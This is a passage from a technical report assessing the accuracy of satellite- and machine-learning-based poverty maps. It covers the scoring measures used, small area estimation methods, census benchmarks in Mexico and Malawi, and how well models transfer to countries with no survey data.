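The best-known warning about the poorest places comes from the 2016 study by Jean and colleagues. They pooled clusters from Nigeria, Tanzania, Uganda and Malawi and ran separate tests on those below various consumption levels. *Can We Measure Poverty from Outer Space?* (2016), a Center for Global Development blog post, reported that R² fell to about 0.1 near the global poverty line. Below that line, the image model's r² was on average only 0.04 higher than that of night lights. Below twice the line, the gain was 0.10, which Jean and colleagues describe as an 81% increase, implying an r² of about 0.22 for the image model. Below three times the line, the same calculation gives about 0.34.

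Most of this decline probably reflects the narrower range of consumption, not larger errors. Across all clusters, the pooled models explained between 44% and 59% of the variation in consumption or assets. If log consumption follows a bell curve and a model with an r² of 0.44 makes errors of the same size everywhere, its r² would be about 0.22 among the poorest half of places and 0.15 among the poorest fifth. A ministry that has to rank the poorest places still has a problem, because the differences between those places are small compared with the errors.

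The same blog post converts R² into a share of correct decisions. Its author added random noise to Tanzanian survey data until the noisy version had a chosen R², then counted how many clusters it put on the correct side of the poverty line. An R² of 0.55 gave about 75%, and a value near 0.1 gave about 60%. If the line runs through the middle of a bell curve, the formula 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π gives nearly the same shares, 77% and 60%, and it gives 82% for an r² of 0.70.

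For Tanzania as a whole, 75% is a better estimate than 60%. The low R² describes comparisons among poor clusters, whereas sorting the whole country into poor and non-poor includes many easy cases.

Newer maps have better national scores but are still less accurate for the poorest places. In Sri Lanka, Algama and colleagues' best model found 83% of the poorest quarter of small divisions but only 55% of the poorest 100. Using only satellite and map data, they found 44% of the poorest 100, and using only phone data, 34%. The 55% may be too high because of the possible leakage through the image features. Random choice would find at most about 4%, so these rankings are still useful for deciding where to send survey teams.

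Recall usually falls as the target group gets smaller. If wealth follows a bell curve, a map with an r² of 0.70 identifies about 68% of the poorest fifth of places, 54% of the poorest twentieth and 43% of the poorest hundredth. Comparing a programme's recall for the poorest 1% with another study's recall for the poorest 25% is therefore a poor way to judge which map is better.

With a fixed line of 20 on the International Wealth Index, the 2026 model by Pettersson and colleagues, which had an R² of 0.75, misclassified 20% of the places truly below the line and 13% of those truly above it. Shrinkage tends to produce this imbalance when the line is well below the average, so poor places are more likely to miss out than other places are to benefit by mistake.

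### Scores for a validation report

The last column applies to the example country, where the programme is for the poorest fifth of places and the model has a national R² of 0.70.

| What to report | Reason | Example country |
|---|---|---|
| R² and r² on hidden places | A gap between them means that the predictions have an offset or the wrong scale | 0.70 for both |
| R² of a model with only urban or rural status as input | Shows how much the images add | 0.59 |
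| R² and rank correlation inside towns and inside the countryside | Programmes often choose among places of the same kind | R² of 0.27 in each |
| Noise ceiling, nationally and for each group | Separates survey error from model error | 0.94 nationally, 0.86 in each group |
| Average absolute error, in units of the index | R² depends on how unequal the country is, and this score does not | 0.28 household standard deviations |
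| Spread of predictions divided by spread of labels | Measures shrinkage, which distorts counts below a fixed line | 0.84 |
| Average error for each group known in advance, such as provinces or farming zones | A clear error here is a fault, and a constant added to the group's predictions may repair it | Near 0 |
| Recall at the programme's budget, nationally and for each group | Gives the share of the poorest places that the programme would reach | About 60% nationally |
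| Rural share of the chosen places, by map and by survey | Shows whether aid drifts toward towns or the countryside | 100% by map, 99% by survey |
| Share of places on the wrong side of a fixed eligibility line, separately for poor and other places | One combined figure would conceal how many poor places lose out | About 50% of poor places, 7% of others |
| Number of test places in each group, and the range of scores over repeated splits | A score from a few dozen places can be luck | Depends on the survey |

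## Checking the map against a census

A survey value for a village or district is itself an estimate, so checking a map against survey data means comparing one estimate with another. A census would be a better reference because it covers everyone, but few censuses collect data on income or consumption. Economists have dealt with this by treating a very large survey as if it were a census or by building a second poverty map from census data.

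### Unbiased but imprecise

A direct estimate is the share of poor households among those surveyed in an area, weighted to account for each household's chance of selection. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated surveys would equal the true rate, but a single estimate can be far off.

*Small Area Estimation with Geospatial Data* (Merfeld, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a primer written for the UN Statistical Commission, uses Malawi as an example. The country's 2019 survey gives reliable poverty rates for its 32 districts. But at the next level down, the survey reached no households in 121 of the 420 traditional authorities, and a median of 32 in the rest. If half the households in an area are poor, a sample of 32 has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/32) = 0.088, so an estimate from the survey alone could easily fall anywhere from 33% to 67%. The real uncertainty is larger,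 because neighbouring households tend to be alike.

This kind of noise lowers every map's r² by the same factor on average (the noise ceiling), so it doesn't by itself change the maps' ranking. The ranking can still be wrong because r² ignores a constant error, and because some methods mix the survey's own result into the estimate being tested.

Suppose that true poverty rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across areas, and that a model trained elsewhere predicts them with typical errors of about 9 points. With 32 surveyed households in each area, the scores are:

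| Estimates | r² against the survey | R² against the true rates |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Model alone, with every rate 10 points too high | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Direct survey estimates | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Average of survey and model, about half each | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The direct estimates match the survey perfectly because they come from it. They are slightly less accurate than the model's predictions when both are compared with the true rates, and the average of the two is the most accurate. Withholding areas from the model doesn't help test this average, because calculating it requires survey data from those same areas.

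The World Bank criticises the r² scores (squared correlations) usual in machine-learning papers because they miss systematic errors, such as every predicted poverty rate being 10 points too high. That error would lower R², the coefficient of determination, from 0.50 to 0.17 against the survey.

### How small area estimation works

The last row of the table is a simple case of small area estimation. Fay and Herriot used this approach in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places in the United States. An analyst fits a regression of the areas' direct estimates on characteristics of the areas, then combines the two:

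estimate = w × survey + (1 − w) × model,

where w is the variance of the model's errors divided by the sum of that variance and the survey's sampling variance. In the example, w = 0.0075/(0.0075 + 0.0078) = 0.49. With 320 surveyed households it would be 0.91, and with none it is zero. The method needs some care with very small samples. If all the surveyed households in an area are poor, the estimated sampling variance is zero and w becomes 1, so analysts smooth the variances across areas first.

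This is an area-level model. Household-level models use more detail, and the World Bank has supported census-based maps of this type for decades. The version that Elbers, Lanjouw and Lanjouw published in 2003 works as follows:

1. Find questions that the survey and the census both asked, such as household size, schooling and housing.
2. In the survey, regress the logarithm of consumption on the answers.
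3. Predict consumption for every household in the census, and add random draws to represent what the regression can't explain, both for the area as a whole and for each household.
4. Calculate the share of households below the poverty line in each area. Repeat the draws many times and average the results.

Without the random draws, shrinkage toward the mean would leave too few households under a low poverty line.

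The World Bank now recommends a refinement called the empirical best predictor. It uses the consumption of an area's surveyed households to adjust that area's estimate, much as w does above. In areas with no surveyed households, the estimate relies on the model alone.

Satellite data can describe villages but not individual households, so an analyst can predict a poverty rate for each village and take a population-weighted average over the area. Most machine-learning poverty maps use essentially this method, without adjusting the result towards survey data where they exist.

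### A Mexican survey treated as a census

The most thorough test of machine learning against these older methods comes from Mexico. The country's 2015 Intercensal Survey records household income and is large enough to represent each municipality. Researchers turned it into a data set of 3.9 million households in 1,865 municipalities, an average of about 2,100 each, and calculated each municipality's poverty rate from all of its households in the data set. They used these rates as the true values that each method had to estimate.

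Corral, Henderson and Segovia (2025), in *Poverty mapping in the age of machine learning*, used this data set to test maps of the kind that researchers had previously checked only against surveys. They drew 500 samples from it, each resembling an ordinary household survey. For each sample, they trained a gradient-boosting model on the municipalities' direct poverty estimates, with three alternative sets of inputs:

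- municipal averages from the census data;
- publicly available geographic data for each municipality;
- both together.

They also ran the traditional methods on the samples, including household-level models, which need the full census records, and area-level models, which need only municipal figures.

With 500 estimates per municipality, the researchers could calculate both bias and mean squared error. Bias is the average estimate minus the true rate. Mean squared error is the average squared distance from the true rate, which equals the squared bias plus the variance of the estimates. If a municipality's true rate is 40%, a model whose estimates average 46% with a standard deviation of 3 points has a bias of 6 points and a mean squared error of 36 + 9 = 45. Direct estimates that average 40% with a standard deviation of 9 points have no bias but a mean squared error of 81. The biased model's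 estimates are usually closer to the true rate, but nearly all of them are too high.

Using the same Mexican data, Corral, Himelein and colleagues (2021) had already found in *A map of the poor or a poor map?* that every small area method they tried had a lower mean squared error than direct estimates.

*Poverty Mapping in Off-Census Years*, a chapter of the World Bank's online guidelines, describes a test in which gradient boosting with census inputs produced unbiased estimates and a mean squared error that compared favourably with that of the household-level model. This is useful because boosting needs only averages for each place, which statistical offices release more readily than household records.

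The same algorithm matched the true poverty rates poorly when it used only public geographic data. The working paper *Poverty Mapping in the Age of Machine Learning* (Corral Rodas, Henderson and Segovia Juarez, 2023) describes this version as the closest to existing machine-learning maps. It also did not beat the traditional methods in simulations of using the maps to target aid. Better algorithms could do little to improve these results, because the inputs contained too little information about income.

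The working paper concluded that machine learning can rival the traditional methods, but the published article reports that, with the same inputs, machine learning gives more biased estimates, particularly for the poorest areas. The guidelines' finding of no bias may still hold on average, if poverty estimates that are too low in poor municipalities offset estimates that are too high in richer ones. Shrinkage toward the mean would produce that pattern. For a programme looking for the poorest municipalities, the bias in those places matters more than the average bias.

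The test favours the census in some ways. The census inputs and the true rates describe the same households at the same moment, while a real map-maker's census is often several years old. The geographic inputs were averages for whole municipalities, which hide differences between villages that satellites can detect. Mexico is also richer than most of the countries where governments rely on satellite maps, and the guidelines caution against assuming the results hold elsewhere. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how weak inputs perform than of the best that satellite images can do.

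### Two maps of Malawi

van der Weide, Blankespoor and colleagues (2024), in *How accurate is a poverty map based on remote sensing data?*, ran a similar test in a much poorer country. They first combined Malawi's 2010/11 expenditure survey with household records from the 2008 census to estimate poverty in small areas. They then set the census aside and made a second map from the same survey with ready-made remote-sensing data. Since both maps use the same survey, differences between them come mostly from replacing the census.

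The two maps showed the same broad geography of poverty, but some areas had markedly different estimates. The researchers conclude that a remote-sensing map may work well for comparing groups of areas but less well for estimating the poverty rate of a single area. In the working-paper version, van der Weide, Blankespoor and colleagues (2022) called the findings encouraging but noted that this depended somewhat on the criterion.

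Groups are easier to estimate because independent errors partly cancel in an average, but errors shared across a whole region do not. For example, if a model's wealth estimates are consistently too low in places with a type of farming common throughout the north, its average for the north will also be too low.

The Malawian census map used as the reference is also a model's estimate, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in that map. The two maps also share a survey, so if the sampled households happened to be unusually poor, both maps would overstate poverty and still agree.

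A high R² needs a closer look when the reference is itself a model's estimate. Salas (2026) reports that a census-based model reached an R² of 0.842 against official poverty figures, and that satellite foundation models reached 0.683 on a grid of 469-metre cells. The second figure measures how well the satellite models reproduce the census model's estimates, since nobody measured poverty in the cells. If the satellite models detected only what the census model had captured, their r² with official poverty would be roughly 0.842 × 0.683 = 0.58, but this is a loose guess because the two figures are for areas of different sizes.

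### Why other tests look better

Other World Bank research is more favourable. Newhouse's review of studies that combine surveys with satellite or phone data, *Small Area Estimation of Poverty and Wealth Using Geospatial Data*, concludes that such data predict poverty and wealth accurately across space when checked against censuses. *Small Area Estimation of Non Monetary Poverty with Geospatial Data* checked estimates against full censuses in Sri Lanka and Tanzania. Adding geographic data improved precision as much as surveying three times as many households in Sri Lanka and five times as many in Tanzania.

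Merfeld and colleagues estimate that the usual gain in precision is equivalent to having a sample three to seven times as large. For an area with 32 surveyed households and a poverty rate of 50%, this would cut the standard error from 8.8 percentage points to between 3.3 and 5.1. That could be enough for a statistical office to publish a figure it would otherwise withhold.

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies compare the map with different benchmarks. Newhouse and his co-authors mainly ask whether satellite data improve on a survey alone, while Corral and colleagues ask whether the data can replace a census. Results from Mexico show that the answers are compatible. In *Small Area Estimation of Monetary Poverty in Mexico*, Newhouse, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found that combining satellite images with the household survey gave better municipal poverty estimates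 than the survey alone, but their estimates for 2015 were still less accurate than estimates based on the 2010 census.

The target matters even more than the benchmark. eTrade for all's *How data integration can improve socioeconomic measurement* compares four sets of estimates with Mexico's official municipal poverty figures:

| Estimates | Correlation with official poverty | r² |
|---|---|---|
| Asset-based wealth map | 0.60 | 0.36 |
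| Survey alone | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Survey with geographic data | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 2010 census estimates | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The wealth map comes last because its makers trained it on assets, while the official measure uses income. They had more training data and more sophisticated algorithms, but the map still did worse than a survey that is not considered reliable for single municipalities. The table covers only municipalities that the survey reached, so the wealth map would still be useful in the others. The checks in Sri Lanka and Tanzania used non-monetary poverty, which satellites can probably predict more easily than income.

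Results also differ because the favourable estimates use survey data from the areas they describe. Newhouse finds that estimates are significantly more accurate for surveyed areas than for unsurveyed ones. Merfeld and colleagues note that large gaps between satellite-based and census-based estimates occur particularly in areas outside the survey sample. Good average accuracy in surveyed municipalities therefore doesn't show how accurate a map is in the 121 Malawian areas without interviews.

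The evidence is also weaker for small areas. Merfeld and colleagues know of no evidence that traditional linear models give accurate estimates for single villages. They report that deep learning can raise R² at village level by up to 0.2 over gradient boosting, but only with more training data than a typical national survey provides. The favourable results for Mexican municipalities are therefore weak evidence of accuracy for cells 2.4 km wide.

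Researchers still disagree about which statistical model to use. An early draft of a World Bank study found that gradient boosting beat the standard linear model, with correlations about 7.5% higher on average. Corral and colleagues found that machine learning gave more biased estimates from the same inputs. The two studies predicted different targets, since the World Bank study used asset indices in five of its countries, and a model can have both a higher correlation and more bias.

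A second dispute concerns models that predict each household's consumption from data about its area alone. *Poverty Mapping in Off-Census Years* advises against them in most cases. In one of its simulations, when the poverty line was 13, such a model overstated poverty in nearly every area, and when the line was 28, it understated poverty. Without household characteristics, the model gets the spread of consumption within an area wrong, so an analyst can't know beforehand whether it will overstate or understate poverty.

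Dang, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alternative Approaches to Small Area Estimation of Poverty*, tested several methods on five rounds of Mexican and Brazilian census data and found much smaller differences. Models with household-level or village-level inputs were about equally accurate, and they tended to be more accurate than models with only area-level inputs. No method was best everywhere.

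They attribute part of the earlier disagreement to survey weights. Each surveyed household in a large city may represent thousands of others, so using the raw weights in a linear model can let a few big municipalities dominate the fit. In Mexico, linear models were much less accurate without rescaled weights. A study that reports a large advantage for machine learning over a linear model should therefore describe how it handled the weights.

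### Checking one map against another

When there is no census, a ministry may compare two published maps and be reassured if they agree. In *A Comparative Analysis of Wealth Index Predictions in Africa*, Karsai, Kertész and Espín-Noboa (2024) compared three maps across six countries, one by Chi and colleagues, one by Lee and Braithwaite, and their own. The last two both predict the International Wealth Index, which runs from 0 to 100, so Karsai and colleagues could directly compare the two maps' predictions for places within 500 metres of each other.

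To help interpret the results, the table includes two benchmarks for the correlation between the maps. If the maps' errors are unrelated, this correlation should equal the product of their correlations with the truth, r₁ × r₂. Whatever the errors are, it can't fall below r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)). Both benchmarks are calculated from the test scores that each map's makers reported, treating those scores as r².

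| Country | Typical gap, in index points | Correlation between the maps | Expected with unrelated errors | Lowest possible given the reported scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 7 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Uganda | 20 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Gabon | 25 | 0.73 | no score for one map | no score for one map |
| Liberia | 11 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| South Africa | 23 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
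| Rwanda | 22 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.57 |

In Sierra Leone and Uganda, the maps rank places about as similarly as two good maps with separate errors would. In Rwanda, the correlation is too low for both maps to be as accurate at the matched places as in their test villages, unless wealth changed a great deal in the four to five years between the two surveys. The comparison covers only 653 Rwandan places, and these may vary less in wealth than the test villages did.

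Two maps can rank places similarly but disagree widely on levels. In Uganda, both maps used surveys from the same years, yet the average prediction across all places was 22 on one map and 42 on the other. A ministry that counted the places below a line of 30 would get very different totals from the two maps. At least one map is badly wrong about levels, but the comparison can't show which, because most of these places have never been surveyed.

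Karsai and colleagues also checked the maps against changes in national income per person. This check can suggest that a map's average is implausible, but it can't show which of two rankings of villages is more accurate.

Agreement between two poverty maps is weaker evidence than disagreement. Maps trained on asset labels from the same surveys, with similar satellite data, tend to make the same mistakes, such as overestimating wealth in poor districts that have electricity. They could correlate at 0.95 and both be poor guides to consumption. The places where they disagree are good candidates for field visits.

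### When there is no recent census

An old census is still worth using. In Mexico, estimates from a census five years out of date were more accurate than estimates from a current survey combined with satellite data. Dang and colleagues found that models without household-level inputs work better when the census is old, so an analyst can use village averages from the census as inputs alongside current satellite data. Merfeld and colleagues expect this combination to improve accuracy but know of no study that measures by how much. A census from 1984, like the Democratic Republic of Congo's, is probably too old to help much.

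A map-maker can also test the method in a similar country that has a census. Researchers who mapped poverty in Chad, Guinea, Mali and Niger, which lacked recent census data, checked their approach in Burkina Faso, which had it. They used the same survey questions and the same kinds of geographic data in all five countries. A bad result in Burkina Faso would have been a strong reason not to publish the map of Chad, though a good result doesn't prove that the map is right.

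The national survey can still provide two checks. The first compares the model's predictions with the survey's direct estimates in areas hidden from the model. The mean squared difference, minus the average sampling variance, estimates the model's true mean squared error. In the earlier example, that is 0.0153 − 0.0078 = 0.0075. The model will look worse than it is if the sampling variance doesn't account for similarity between neighbouring households. The second check adds up the map's estimates for each region and compares them with the survey's regional rate, which is much more precise. Some map-makers rescale their estimates to match the regional rate. The size of the adjustment is worth reporting, since a large one suggests that the model's assumptions don't hold.

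If the stakes justify it, the government can pay for a more precise survey to check the map against. At a poverty rate of 50%, a standard error of 3 percentage points requires about 280 households per area. Surveying 30 randomly chosen areas this way would take roughly 8,300 interviews, more than the 6,172 households used for Togo's map. It would take even more if the interviewers visited only a few villages in each area.

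*Poverty Mapping in Off-Census Years* advises against publishing a map if the analyst can neither limit the bias nor measure the error reasonably well. That is sound advice for official poverty rates, which people will read as facts about their own district, but it is harder to follow in an emergency, when a government will choose which places to help whether or not it has a map. Merfeld and colleagues regard satellite data as second best to a recent census, but find that estimates combining satellite and survey data are usually more reliable than those from the survey alone. The evidence from Malawi and Mexico doesn't support publishing a poverty rate for each area, but it does support using such a map to choose a group of poor areas, with local checks before any single area is left out.

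## Using the map in a country with no training survey

Of the 135 countries on the map by Chi and colleagues, 79 had no survey in the training data. A government in one of these countries has no local survey to check the map against, so it has to rely on tests in which researchers leave a surveyed country out of the training data and compare the model's predictions there with the survey. Marty and Duhaut (2024) ran this test for 59 countries in *Global poverty estimation using private and public sector big data sources*, using the same inputs and algorithms for each. The squared correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth ranged from 0.14 to 0.85 across countries.

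### Four reasons for a lower score

The new country may look different from the training countries. A model trained on dry grassland with thatched and metal roofs has no examples of rice terraces or concrete apartment blocks. Models built from decision trees can hardly predict a village to be richer than any in the training data, because each tree predicts something close to the average label of similar training villages. Lee and Braithwaite (2020), in *High-Resolution Poverty Maps in Sub-Saharan Africa*, expect this limit to matter when a model moves between continents. A map-maker can check for unfamiliar places without local labels by comparing the new country's inputs with the training inputs.

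Places can also look the same but differ in wealth. A metal roof may mark a fairly well-off family in one country and be nearly universal in another. In southern Nigeria, gas flares at oil fields make places that are not rich look very bright at night. The model by Yeh and colleagues learned to discount these lights by relying more on daytime images there. A model trained only in countries without oil fields would have no examples to learn this from. Comparing the new country's inputs with the training data may not reveal the problem, because each input can fall within the range seen in training.

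The zero point of the DHS wealth index differs between countries, so a model trained on it can at best rank a new country's villages by wealth. Lee and Braithwaite first tried to predict this index across countries, found the results unsatisfactory and switched to the International Wealth Index, which uses the same weights in every country.

Wealth may also vary less in the new country. Errors of the same size then give a lower R², as they do within towns or within the countryside. Marty and Duhaut found higher scores in countries where wealth varied more.

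| Cause | r² | R² | Average error in index units | Visible without local labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places look different | Falls | Falls | Grows | Yes, from the inputs |
| Same look, different wealth | Falls, unless all places shift by the same amount | Falls | Grows | No |
| Label on another scale | Unchanged | Falls, often below zero | Grows | Yes, from how the indices were built |
| Less variation in wealth | Falls | Falls | Unchanged | Partly, if a national survey gives the spread |

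A map can match a local survey poorly for several reasons at once. *Micro-Estimates of Wealth for all Low- and Middle-Income Countries* compares the map with a survey by the charity GiveDirectly in two Kenyan counties. Across 44 grid cells, the map explained only 21% of the variation in a household poverty score. The researchers note that predicted wealth varied half as much across these cells as across Kenya. The usual statistical correction for a narrow range raises the 21% to about 35%, so the narrow range explains only part of the poor match. The poverty score also covers education and consumption, which the map doesn't predict, and 44 cells is a small sample.

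### How an offset lowers R² but not r²

To see how much an error in the general level of wealth costs, measure everything in standard deviations of the new country's village values. Let r be the correlation between predictions and labels, d the average amount by which the predictions are too high or too low, and v the standard deviation of the predictions. Then

R² = r² − d² − (v − r)².

Mean squared error is smallest when the spread v equals r, because the last term is then zero. The table assumes an r² of 0.65, so the best spread is 0.81.

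| Predictions in the new country | r² | R² |
|---|---|---|
| No offset, best spread | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Same, but all too high by half a standard deviation | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Same, but all too high by one standard deviation | 0.65 | −0.35 |
| No offset, but twice the best spread | 0.65 | 0.00 |

The map with an R² of −0.35 does worse than giving every village the national average, but it ranks the villages exactly as well as the map with an R² of 0.65.

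In Marty and Duhaut's tests, the predictions for Sierra Leone were systematically too high, so they had a squared correlation (r²) of 0.70 with the survey values but an R² of only 0.21. If the offset accounts for the whole gap of 0.49, the predictions were too high by about 0.7 standard deviations. If the distributions are also bell curves, such a map would put only about 3% of villages below a poverty line that 20% truly fall below. In Mozambique, the two scores were similar.

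### How pooling countries changes the score

Researchers often put the villages of all the hidden countries into one scatter plot and report a single score. Differences between countries are easy to predict, so they inflate this score much as the gap between town and country inflates a national one. The pooled score is a weighted average:

pooled R² = s × B + (1 − s) × W.

Here, s is the share of the variance that lies between countries, B is the R² for the national averages, and W is the R² within countries after removing each country's offset.

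If four countries have average wealth of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the variance between countries is 1.25. If villages also vary around their national average with a variance of 1, the total variance is 2.25, so s, the between-country share, is 1.25/2.25 = 0.56.

| Map | B | W | Pooled R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every village its true national average | 1 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Adds weak local detail to the true national averages | 1 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
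| Has good local detail, but every national average is wrong by 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

The first map does not help a ministry choose among its own villages. The third is the best of the three for that purpose, despite having the lowest pooled score. A government also needs satellites least for estimating national averages, since it can usually get a rough figure from national accounts.

Pooling data from several countries can reverse the ranking of two models. Marty and Duhaut compared their model with the one by Yeh and colleagues for African countries. Their model had a higher pooled r² (0.75 against 0.67) but a lower average within-country r² (0.60 against 0.70). A government in an unsurveyed African country that wants to rank its villages should give more weight to the within-country average.

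Pooling countries can also lower r². When Chi and colleagues compared their map with 15 censuses, r² averaged 0.86 within countries but was 0.72 when the countries were pooled. Their predictions and census indices both measure wealth relative to the rest of the same country, so the pooled data contained few easily predicted differences between countries and mixed 15 different scales.

### What happened when researchers crossed borders

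Jean and colleagues ran the early tests in 2016, with models from five African countries. A model trained in Malawi explained only 19% of the variation in Nigeria, far less than a model trained in Nigeria did. They still concluded that their models generally worked well in other countries. How well a model transferred therefore depended a good deal on the pair of countries.

In *Can Human Development be Measured with Satellite Imagery?* (2017), Head, Manguin and colleagues applied the same method in Rwanda, Nigeria, Haiti and Nepal, but they retrained the network and the final regression in each country. The study therefore did not test whether a model trained in one country works in another. The R² for wealth was 0.74 in both African countries, 0.64 in Nepal and 0.51 in Haiti. These figures show that the method works on other continents when local labels are available, in this case from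 289 survey clusters in Nepal and about 440 in Haiti.

The study's failures are more relevant to a country without labels. An earlier version, with default settings and fewer images, reached 0.71 in Rwanda but only 0.35 in Nepal. In Haiti, leaving one setting of the final regression at its default value lowered the R² for wealth by at least 0.13. The researchers could see and fix this because they had survey values to check the predictions against. In an unsurveyed country, a map-maker would have to choose the settings using other countries' data and would not find out if they were wrong.

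Head and colleagues also tried to predict outcomes besides wealth. The R² for access to electricity was 0.69 in Rwanda and 0.24 in Nepal, and for the number of mosquito nets it was 0.05 in Haiti and 0.63 in Nepal. A place's appearance in satellite images evidently doesn't indicate the same living conditions everywhere, though wealth was the outcome they predicted best in all four countries.

The most cited result comes from Yeh and colleagues, who trained a model on surveys from some of 23 African countries and predicted village wealth in the others, rotating until they had tested every country. The model explained 70% of the variation on average and at least 50% in every country. The 70% is an average of r² values, so it doesn't measure whether predictions for a country are consistently too high or too low.

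Chi and colleagues repeated the exercise with 56 countries on several continents, each time training on 55 and testing on the one left out. Marty and Duhaut put the average r² of that map at 0.59. Chi and colleagues attribute their slightly lower score to the greater variety of countries. Marty and Duhaut's own model had an average r² of 0.55 across all countries, and its regional averages of 0.60 in Africa, 0.55 in the Americas and 0.43 in Europe and Asia fit that explanation.

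Lee and Braithwaite report much higher figures. They left each of 25 African countries out of training in turn and got an average R² of 0.86, only slightly below the 0.88 of models trained within each country. R² ranged from 0.60 in South Africa to 0.93 in Mozambique. South Africa was the richest of the 25, so the other 24 had few examples of comparable wealth.

These scores need some caution because, earlier in this report, sampling noise and displacement together limited even a perfect model to about 0.85. Lee and Braithwaite's method for handling displaced coordinates may partly explain the scores. They predict the wealth of every populated place near a cluster's published point, divide these places into a poorer, a middle and a richer third, and keep the third that best matches the cluster's surveyed wealth. If three villages near the point have predicted values of 20, 35 and 50, and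 the survey value is 48, averaging all three gives 35, which is 13 points off. Keeping only the richest gives 50, which is 2 points off, even if the interviewers visited the middle village.

Narrowing the locations is a sensible way to clean training data, but doing it to test clusters would let the survey value influence the prediction it is later used to check. Lee and Braithwaite write that they narrowed the locations only for training and kept test data separate, but their description of the scoring leaves some doubt. The first round of narrowing raised the score for Kenya, as a hidden country, by 15 points. Better training data could have caused that rise, so it doesn't prove a leak. Until someone repeats the test with ordinary averages for the hidden clusters, 0.86 is not a safe estimate of the score in a new country.

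The WILDS benchmark, a set of tests published in 2021 for models used on unfamiliar data, includes a task called PovertyMap based on the African data of Yeh and colleagues. The task holds whole countries out of training and scores a model by its correlation with wealth among urban places or among rural places, whichever is lower. An ordinary network had a correlation of 0.78 across all places but 0.45 in the weaker group, or r² values of 0.61 and 0.20. Training methods designed for unfamiliar data did no better in the original tests, scoring 0.39 to 0.44. C-Mixup, a 2022 method that trains on blends of examples with similar labels, reached 0.53, an r² of 0.28. The headline figure of 70% obscures the difficulty of predicting wealth within towns or within the countryside in a new country, since a large part of it comes from telling the two apart.

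Results from Tempov, a 2026 foundation model by Zheng and colleagues, show most clearly that a model used in a new country can predict ranks better than levels. With training data from the target country and year, its r² across 34 African countries was 0.68 and its R² was 0.64. With no data from the target country, r² stayed above 0.65 but R² fell further, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of predicting the general level across borders. Where a country had its own survey, adding all the other countries' surveys left r² at 0.68 and R² at 0.63, so the foreign data didn't help but did little harm.

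### A harder move: refugee settlements

All these tests move a model between national populations. Ndung'u, Daoud and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning for Socioeconomic Estimation in Forced-Displacement Settings*, moved one to refugees, internally displaced people, returnees and their host communities in South Sudan, Cameroon and Zambia. They started with a model trained on 1.2 million households from DHS surveys of 36 African countries. They cite an R² of 0.72 for an earlier model of this type in held-out countries.

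Without further training, the model largely failed. The third column of the table shows the square of each reported correlation, which is the highest R² that shifting and rescaling the predictions could achieve.

| Country | R² without further training | r², the most that rescaling could recover | R² after further training (main results) | R² after further training (appendix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
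| South Sudan | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Cameroon | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Zambia | −0.49 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The predictions for Zambia clearly had an offset or a wrong scale, since R² was far below r². Even with that corrected, the map would have had almost no ability to rank places. The predictions were bunched near the average of the original training data.

Part of the failure may come from the label. The new index includes food consumption and land, and for some of the South Sudanese data it leaves out assets because that survey didn't cover them. A model trained to predict household assets would rank places differently from this index even if it predicted the assets correctly.

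The researchers then continued the training with 608 labelled grid cells from the three countries, holding out some regions for testing, and the pooled R² rose to 0.40. The two sets of country results in the table disagree, and the study doesn't explain why, so the pooled figure is safer to quote. The before-and-after comparison for South Sudan is also less reliable, because the test places were probably different. The R² and mean squared error imply that the variance of its test labels was about 230 before the extra training and 43 or 75 after it. In Zambia the implied variance was about 57 before and 61 or 81 after, which makes its improvement more believable.

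The model was more accurate in cells that overlap a camp (R² of 0.66) than elsewhere (0.41). The labels varied about equally in the two groups, so a wider range of wealth doesn't explain the difference. Less noisy labels could be part of the reason, because camp cells often contain more than 50 surveyed households, while some other cells contain only a few. The cells are 6.72 km wide and also include people living around the camp, so the higher R² is weak evidence that the model can tell one part of a camp from another.

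### Why the published figures differ so much

| Work | Where the model had to predict | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jean and colleagues | Nigeria, after training in Malawi | Share of variation explained | 0.19 |
| Head and colleagues | Haiti and Nepal, after training there | R² | 0.51 and 0.64 |
| Yeh and colleagues | Hidden African countries | r², average of countries | 0.70 |
| Chi and colleagues | Hidden countries worldwide | r², average of countries | 0.59 |
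| Lee and Braithwaite | Hidden African countries | R², average of countries | 0.86 |
| WILDS PovertyMap | Hidden African countries | r² in the worse of town and countryside | 0.20 |
| Marty and Duhaut | Hidden countries worldwide | r², average of countries, and pooled | 0.55 and 0.64 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Hidden African countries | r² | Above 0.65 |
| Ndung'u and colleagues | Refugee settings, before and after local training | R² | −0.49 to 0.08, then 0.40 |

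The largest gaps have little to do with algorithm quality. The 0.70 and the 0.20 come from the same data, and the difference comes mainly from scoring town and countryside separately. The number of training countries also matters, because a larger set is more likely to include some that resemble the new country. Jean and colleagues used one at a time, while the later studies used at least a dozen. Studies limited to Africa tend to score higher than worldwide ones.

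The choice of label changes what a model has to predict. Chi and colleagues predict how wealthy each place is relative to the rest of its country, so their scores don't penalise a model for misjudging how rich the whole country is. A model that predicts the International Wealth Index, or another index shared across countries, also has to get the country's overall wealth right if researchers score it by R².

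For ranking villages in an unsurveyed African country, an r² of 0.6 to 0.7 is a reasonable expectation, though 0.5 or lower is quite possible. Among rural villages alone, it will probably be much lower. There is no comparable figure for predicting the level of wealth. The average R² from other countries is of little use here, because the offset between predicted and actual wealth in one country can't be used to predict the offset in another.

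### Remedies that need no local labels

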